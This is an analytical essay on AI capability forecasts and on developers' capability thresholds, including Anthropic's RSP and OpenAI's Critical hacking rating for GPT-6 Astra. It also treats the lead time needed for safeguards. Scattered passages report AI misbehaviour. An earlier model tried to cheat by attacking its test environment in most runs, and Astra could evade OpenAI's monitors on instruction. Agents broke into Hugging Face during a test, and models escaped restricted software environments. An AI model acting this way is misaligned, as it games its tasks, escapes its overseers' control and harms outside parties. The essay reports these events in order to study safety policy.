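5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ...  =  5 / (1 − 0.9)  =  50 months
```

The model therefore predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length in about four years, whether it can now do tasks that take an hour or only a second. Such a curve needs strong evidence, and titotal found little in the historical data. Assuming faster growth isn't absurd, since AI that helps with research could cause it, but here the predicted date depended mostly on the shape of the curve.

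GPT-5's results in August 2025 gave critics some early data. According to tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, it could handle tasks that take people about 25 minutes with an 80% success rate. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had also scored 75% on a test of fixing software bugs, below the scenario's prediction of 85% by the end of August. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, was more favorable and concluded that all the August predictions had essentially come true by the end of September, although these were the easiest to check.

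### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts first moved later and then earlier. At the start of 2026, they were forecasting when an automated coder would arrive, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the dates moved mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

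In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.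 Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR found most informative. When METR included models from every developer, the rate was 1.4 times instead of 1.9 times. If AI were responsible for 80% of that increase too, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.3 times.

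### How the predictions compare with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table gives their August judgments on the scenario's predictions for 2026.

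| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI companies automate much of their coding early in the year | About right |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | No sign of it |
| Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones | About right |
| The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Probably not |
| The public comes to see AI as a major issue | Largest error, on the survey they had chosen |

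The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and the construction of data centers. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. In reply, one forecaster pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, a sign that customers find AI useful.

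If METR's estimate is right, the speed-up of research had gone from well behind the scenario to ahead of it by November. All the later dates depend on that speed-up. But the boldest predictions in *AI 2027* don't begin until March 2027, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September, could fully automate AI research. So far the scenario's predictions have been good on coding and rather bad on politics.

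### Altman's calendar

Sam Altman gave a much shorter forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

The statement about agents was an observation, since half of 2025 had already passed. It was fair if "real cognitive work" means useful programming, but too generous if it means doing an employee's job. Even in the autumn of 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

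Altman was right about novel insights. AI helped prove famous theorems in 2026, which satisfies any reasonable reading of his forecast. On a loose reading, the forecast had already come true when he made it, because in May 2025 Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that found a faster way to multiply certain small grids of numbers.

The prediction about robots isn't due yet, and its wording will make it hard to grade. Factory robots were doing tasks in the real world long before 2025, so Altman presumably meant robots that can handle varied tasks in unfamiliar places. He didn't say how many tasks they would handle or how reliably.

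That leaves one clear success, one observation and one prediction still open. This is a respectable result for three sentences, but it isn't evidence that AI develops in stages. Altman gave no reason why robots should come after insights, and if robots arrived late, we couldn't tell from his calendar whether to expect automated research later too.

### Forecasting from a curve

Forecasters can also extend a trend instead of using stages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most influential trend in AI, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

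METR pays experts to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

```
log(chance of success / chance of failure)  =  a − b × log₂(human time)
```

Here *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. For GPT-5 this was 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, since a model usually finishes much faster than a person.

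The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Starting from 16 hours, two years of doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, while doubling every four months gives about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

METR's older tasks also ran out at about sixteen hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable. In November, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth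 continued on tasks a computer can check, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Statisticians have found the growth rate more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are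 tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the human times are experts' estimates, not measurements.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would put real work about 20 months behind the benchmark. A constant gap would merely delay a forecast, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

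Forecasters also need an endpoint to get a date from a trend, and choosing one reintroduces a stage. When Kokotajlo used time horizons to forecast the automated coder, he had to decide what horizon such a system would have. In April 2026 he cut his estimate of that horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, he and his colleagues called it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does.

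They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an endpoint of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The endpoint is easier to defend, but the starting point relies partly on surveys in which programmers judge their own speed.

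Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him almost the same date, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the three forecasts are less independent than they look, as ten steps can be. He chose the main assumptions for all three methods, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

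### What milestones add

A trend can show that AI is improving without showing what the improvement will lead to. To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to say how better coding would speed up research, and by how much. Readers can use this mechanism to work out which evidence to look for. For instance, the superhuman AI researcher differs from the superhuman coder largely in research judgment, and the scenario allows five months to get from the coder to the researcher. The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks are a reason to think it could take longer. Someone with only the time-horizon curve wouldn't know that these results mattered more than another success at programming.

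Milestones also let people check a forecast before its final date. A developer that predicts only AGI can't be shown to be wrong until the predicted year arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this complaint about Anthropic, which had forecast "powerful AI" without predicting any earlier milestones.

Early checks are most informative when the steps share a cause, because success at one step is then evidence that later steps will succeed too. In the example with ten independent steps, success at the first raises the chance of completing all ten from 0.6% to only 1%. In the example where AI is either an easy or a hard problem, the same success raises it from 30% to 50%. This dependence between steps also makes it a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

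Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed scenario, compare its pace with that of actual events, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast. This works only for milestones that are connected. A single pace is reasonable for coding and automated research, because the first leads to the second. It makes less sense for the scenario's predictions about China, which had not come true by August 2026 even though coding was close to schedule. A forecaster who averaged the two would have expected automated research to arrive later because of a political decision in Beijing that it doesn't depend on.

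## Capability thresholds as triggers for safeguards

A company that can't predict when AI will be able to take over its research can still decide now what it will do once tests show that ability. This kind of decision is called an if-then commitment. It specifies a dangerous ability, a way to measure it, the safeguards a model with that ability needs, and usually what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon, the company won't release the model until its safeguards reliably block such requests. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold.

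A developer with separate thresholds for hacking, biology and AI research can respond to whichever one a model reaches first. It doesn't need to know which ability comes next, as it would with a plan tied to an era.

Within each kind of danger, though, the developer still puts the thresholds in order, writes detailed rules for the next one or two, and leaves the rest for later. This works only if models improve slowly enough for people to test them at each threshold and write the next set of rules.

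### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 called for stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

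Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. It later explained that it couldn't specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and hoped to know more when they were closer (Anthropic, 2026). It also expected that some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from a hostile government, would be too hard for one company, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. This forecast that political concern would grow in step with AI's abilities turned out to be too optimistic.

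Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in an October 2024 note, kept with the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Small AI models called classifiers would check each request, and each answer as the main model wrote it, so they could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Slower and more thorough checks would follow. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) and retrain the classifiers to catch them. Vetted customers with a good reason could get exceptions.

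Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025 for its new model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Eight days earlier it had amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company that writes its own commitments can change the required safeguards as well as the threshold when a model gets close to it.

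### Biology tests and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic can't make a strong case that its models are safe or that they are dangerous, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". The models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, but a good score on a written test doesn't show that a beginner with a model's help could grow a virus.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 questions about laboratory knowledge that people usually pick up through practice, with a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes because a refusal may hide knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out. Astra passed the warning threshold on three of four such tests, but OpenAI thinks two of the three may have become too easy to be informative.

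Experiments in real laboratories give better evidence, since researchers can compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, but they are slow. Anthropic supported a large experiment and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

A test result that arrives after a model has been replaced is useful if it shows a risk. If beginners did much better with the old model, they would probably do at least as well with its successor. But if the old model didn't help them, the new one could still be harmful. When testing takes longer than a model generation, a developer therefore has to decide what to do before the results arrive.

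Anthropic has chosen to apply the stricter safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger. Some of the burden falls on legitimate users, because classifiers also block some harmless work. Precaution also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

### What version 3.0 changed

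Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares version 3.0 with the previous version, using the analysis in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Williams and Freund wrote this post for the research organization GovAI, and it gives their own views.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No commitment to pause |
| Levels with specified safeguards | Two beyond current abilities | The next one only |
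| Protecting weights from state hackers | A commitment for higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Threshold for automated research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| New public documents | | A risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also promised to try to match any competitor that had better safeguards at a similar cost. The goals in its roadmap are public but not binding.

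It mainly argued that one company can't make AI safe by pausing alone, because if Anthropic paused and others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave the company a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it into expensive safeguards or a pause.

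The threshold for automated research shows how this pressure might work. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an "affirmative case", an explanation of how it had reduced the risk from a model that might pursue goals of its own. However, it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it didn't think the policy required.

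The new threshold may be no easier to apply. METR's October estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up has a range that includes a doubling. The estimate doesn't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, because METR used a later baseline than the threshold does. But even an estimate made from inside the company wasn't precise enough to show whether the pace had doubled.

Anthropic made three smaller revisions in the spring of 2026. In version 3.1, it specified that the research threshold means a doubling of progress in AI's abilities, not of researchers' productivity. It also stated that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical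 and biological weapons, took effect on May 26 and was still current at the start of July.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind, and some felt misled when Anthropic dropped the commitment. Williams and Freund reply that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. But they also say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, so they understand why some people now trust its promises less.

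The footnote is a better defense of the later versions than of the first, so people who relied on the original wording have the stronger complaint. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version, from October 2024, to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

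Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't keep. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will drop their own commitments without publishing anything similar, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

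Their case for honesty is convincing about the pause, which might have made Anthropic lose its position in the industry, but less convincing about the research threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that its safeguards were adequate, which a company can do without falling behind its competitors.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three separate capability scales, each with two levels. It covers risks of severe harm, by which OpenAI means events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

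| Danger | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one | High |
| Hacking | Removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Critical |
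| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company. But in 2025 OpenAI hadn't worked out what safeguards a Critical model should have. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

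OpenAI's updated framework was not ready in time for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

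OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements for Astra, including tighter isolation from the internet and monitoring of all the model's tool use, and paused only the work that didn't yet meet them. This satisfied the rule only if requirements written after the discovery count as the missing Critical standard. On September 1 the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to approved testers.

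The rating explains only part of what OpenAI did that summer. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the tests of Astra as reasons for its wider slowdown. As part of that slowdown, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitored.

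There was good evidence for the rating, though some of it pointed to a lower one. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and gave it no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, and the UK's AI Security Institute later supported that choice after its own tests on a simulated company network.

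It's harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised by jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. So by the time a model is capable enough to need closer monitoring, it can also be better at evading it.

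*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, described even the standard for High safeguards as "super vague". The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do, with advice from an internal group. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and remain stricter than that developer.

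Sam Altman presented the slowdown as OpenAI keeping its promise to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety. The same month, Anthropic, usually the more cautious company in public, said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies had reversed roles.

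### Precursor tests and the safety buffer

OpenAI had only days between its tests and its announcement. Developers can get more warning by testing for a precursor, an easier ability that a model should have before it acquires the dangerous one. A model that can't find its way around a simple practice network probably can't break into a bank's network. In a dependency graph, the precursor is a prerequisite of the dangerous ability. If it merely tends to come earlier, a model could acquire the dangerous ability without it, and the test would give no warning.

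Anthropic built a safety buffer into its first policy on this principle. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The company planned to test models at least every time effective compute rose fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would show warning signs, and so fail, at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear.

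Suppose the danger appears at 60 units of effective compute, so the warning signs appear at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10 units and sees nothing. Its next test comes at just below 40, where the signs are visible and the danger is still some way off:

```
last clear test:    just under 10
next test:          just under 10 × 4 = 40
danger appears:     10 × 6 = 60
```

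The buffer has to be larger than the gap between tests. If Anthropic had tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test could have come at almost 80 units, too late to give a warning.

The arithmetic is sound, but Anthropic couldn't establish the sixfold figure. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to show such a buffer, because it couldn't predict one confidently with its methods, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need real predictions later.

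### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

Google DeepMind explicitly makes a similar assumption, which it calls approximate continuity, in its 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It assumes that AI's general abilities won't make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, developers can find problems in one model and fix them before the next is much more capable.

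Progress can be approximately continuous and still be fast. If AI multiplies research effort, the inputs to AI development may grow very fast, and abilities could advance as much in a few months as they once did in several years without violating the continuity assumption. Developers who test at fixed dates would then get less warning, so they would do better to test after a fixed amount of progress, as Anthropic first planned.

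Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2024 that tests can show what a model is able to do but can't set an upper limit on it, or reliably predict what later models will do. A model that fails a test might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. OpenAI accepts that tests can't set an upper limit and treats its results as a lower bound. If a new training method produced a sudden leap in capability, developers could not foresee it from tests of the previous model.

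Progress can also look sudden when nothing underneath has jumped. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model has to get every one right:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who measured only completed attacks would see almost nothing and then a leap, while measuring the steps toward an attack would show steady improvement. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used on Astra, gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements on the way to taking control of a program. Tests like this make gradual progress more useful as a warning, but they help only when someone has already thought of the route to the danger.

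Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more in some areas than in others. On an OpenAI test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. On a test of predicting how well altered viruses would package their genes, the two models scored almost the same.

### Dangers that arrive before their thresholds

OpenAI's plan sets separate thresholds for each danger, so it doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. It still applied when hacking reached Critical while self-improvement was below High. But a danger can also appear at a lower capability level than the one where its threshold is set.

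The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case. The framework required OpenAI to have safeguards against a misbehaving model throughout development only at the Critical level. At High, it required them for large-scale use inside the company. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI hadn't rated any model Critical at the time. Its monitoring didn't cover every test or training run in which models used tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers, which it wasn't using in the test, would have prevented the break-in.

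Thresholds also cover only the dangers that a company has listed. Anthropic's old policy had no formal threshold for hacking, only a note that the company was assessing it, and version 3.0 left hacking out. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months after version 3.0, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability on record. A company can still restrict a model when it has no threshold for the danger, but outsiders then have no published commitment to hold it to.

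OpenAI has since started to rely less on ratings. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why any run that trains a leading model by trial and error is safe before continuing it, whatever the model's rating. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped safeguards by how a company is using a model: containment during research, testing and monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This approach would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

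### What thresholds have achieved

Anthropic's best defense of its policy is that the policy led the company to build safeguards. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to develop better classifiers for dangerous biology requests, and found it could do so at a reasonable cost. A team can argue more strongly for such work when the company can't release its next model without it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Some companies also adopted classifiers like Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for these laws, since governments were pressing companies for such plans from 2023 onwards, but having working examples made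 the requirement easier for lawmakers to write.

Astra is evidence that a threshold can change a company's behavior even when the rules behind it are incomplete. OpenAI had defined Critical hacking ability in advance, so its staff didn't first have to argue about whether such a model was dangerous enough to justify delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) openly gave Astra the Critical rating at launch, despite the incentive to avoid it. However, the delay was short, and OpenAI had just had a serious security incident. A company facing a year's delay, with a competitor close behind, would have much more reason to decide that its model fell just below the threshold.

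## Lead time: when work on a safeguard has to start

Within 27 days of announcing that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI tightened its security for the model and released it, but a new law can take years. A planner who waits for a threshold before starting work therefore needs to know how long the safeguard will take and how much warning the threshold gives.

### The timing rule

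Whether work on a safeguard can wait for a warning sign depends on three lengths of time. The lead time (L) runs from the start of work on the safeguard until it is in force. The warning interval (W) runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous ability until the ability appears. The detection delay (D) is the time people take to notice the sign and start work.

```
waiting works if:   W ≥ L + D
months late:        L + D − W
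```

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to complete, and a dangerous ability arrives 8 months after a sign of it appears. If people take 3 months to notice the sign, work starts in month 3 and ends in month 21, so the safeguard is 13 months late. Better monitoring would help only a little, because the safeguard would be 10 months late even if people noticed the sign at once. To finish on time, the planner would have to start 10 months before the sign appeared.

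Cryptographers use a similar rule for quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca adds the number of years that data must stay secret to the number of years needed to replace the encryption. If a hospital must keep records private for 25 years and needs 10 years to change its systems, it should already worry about any quantum computer that might arrive within 35 years, because thieves can copy the records now and decrypt them later.

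### Whether an early start is worth the cost

A safeguard that would be late if people waited may still not be worth starting early, because the danger might never arrive. A simple rule compares the cost with the expected benefit:

```
start early if:   p > C / B
```

Here *p* is the probability that people will need the safeguard before a planner who waited could finish it. *C* is the extra cost of starting now, and *B* is the loss that starting now would avert, which is usually only the harm done while the late safeguard is missing. In the example above, if attacks cost $30 million a month and waiting leaves a gap of 13 months, *B* is $390 million. If starting now costs an extra $20 million, it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 5%.

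| Case | Cost of starting early | Loss averted | Start early if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $20 million | $390 million | 5% |
| The safeguard stops only half the harm | $20 million | $195 million | 10% |
| The early work mostly has to be redone | $60 million | $390 million | 15% |
| The lead time is 9 months, so the gap is 4 | $20 million | $120 million | 17% |
| One irreversible loss of $4 billion | $20 million | $4 billion | 0.5% |

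Starting early is easiest to justify when a safeguard takes a long time to build or the harm it is meant to prevent is irreversible. Waiting is less risky when the safeguard is quick to build.

*p* depends on both how likely the danger is to arrive and how likely the warning is to be too short. If the danger has a 40% chance of arriving and the warning interval has a 75% chance of being under 21 months, *p* is 30%, which is high enough to justify an early start in every row. If the danger has only a 5% chance of arriving, *p* falls to just under 4%, and an early start makes sense only for the irreversible loss. In either case, the planner only needs to judge whether *p* is above the threshold for starting early, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

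The rule considers one safeguard at a time, but few planners can afford every safeguard that passes. It is also unreliable when someone multiplies a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous loss, because almost any precaution can pass that way.

### A warning interval from hacking tests

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success on a range called The Last Ones, in April 2026. The range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average.

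AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details the several ways the tests differed.

| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, but smaller than most companies' networks |
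| Route for the attacker | AISI planted one | AISI planted none |
| Defenders | None | Automated controls, but no staff watching |
| Starting point | Inside the network | More internal access than AISI intended, because of a setup error, but no login details |
| Best result | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and given them no internet access. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168.

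Eight months passed between the two announcements, but the warning interval was probably shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so a model able to beat Zero Energy was in use about three months before AISI published its result. The length of the interval depends even more on which event counts as the first sign. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises, which test one hacking skill at a time, and the first success on those could reasonably be treated as the warning.

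| First sign | Dangerous ability | Warning interval | Delay of an 18-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exercises, April 2025 | Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 17 months | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out the Critical level, August 2026 | 4 months | 17 months |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 months | 16 months |
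| The Last Ones, April 2026 | AISI's announcement, December 2026 | 8 months | 13 months |

The last column again assumes a detection delay of three months. A safeguard that takes 18 months to develop would be late in every row, but only slightly late if planners had acted on the earliest sign. But an early sign is weaker evidence, because a model that can do separate exercises may be unable to combine those skills into an attack.

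The most dangerous ability may not have arrived yet. Neither range had people responding to the attack, so the results don't show that a model could break into a company with an alert security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model solved none of the most difficult challenges on real software and hardware. But AISI regards its result as a minimum, since the models might do more with better tools or instructions.

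Planners can't assume that the next interval will be as long as the last one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

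If a danger lies three doublings beyond the first sign, the November estimate gives 24 months of warning, enough for a safeguard that takes 18 months and a delay of 3 months. The February estimate gives only 14 months, so the same safeguard would be 7 months late. These doubling times are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and it couldn't tell whether the latest models had started a faster trend.

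### How long safeguards take

Real safeguards often take longer than 18 months, even counting only from the first formal step.

| Safeguard | First formal step | In force or published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
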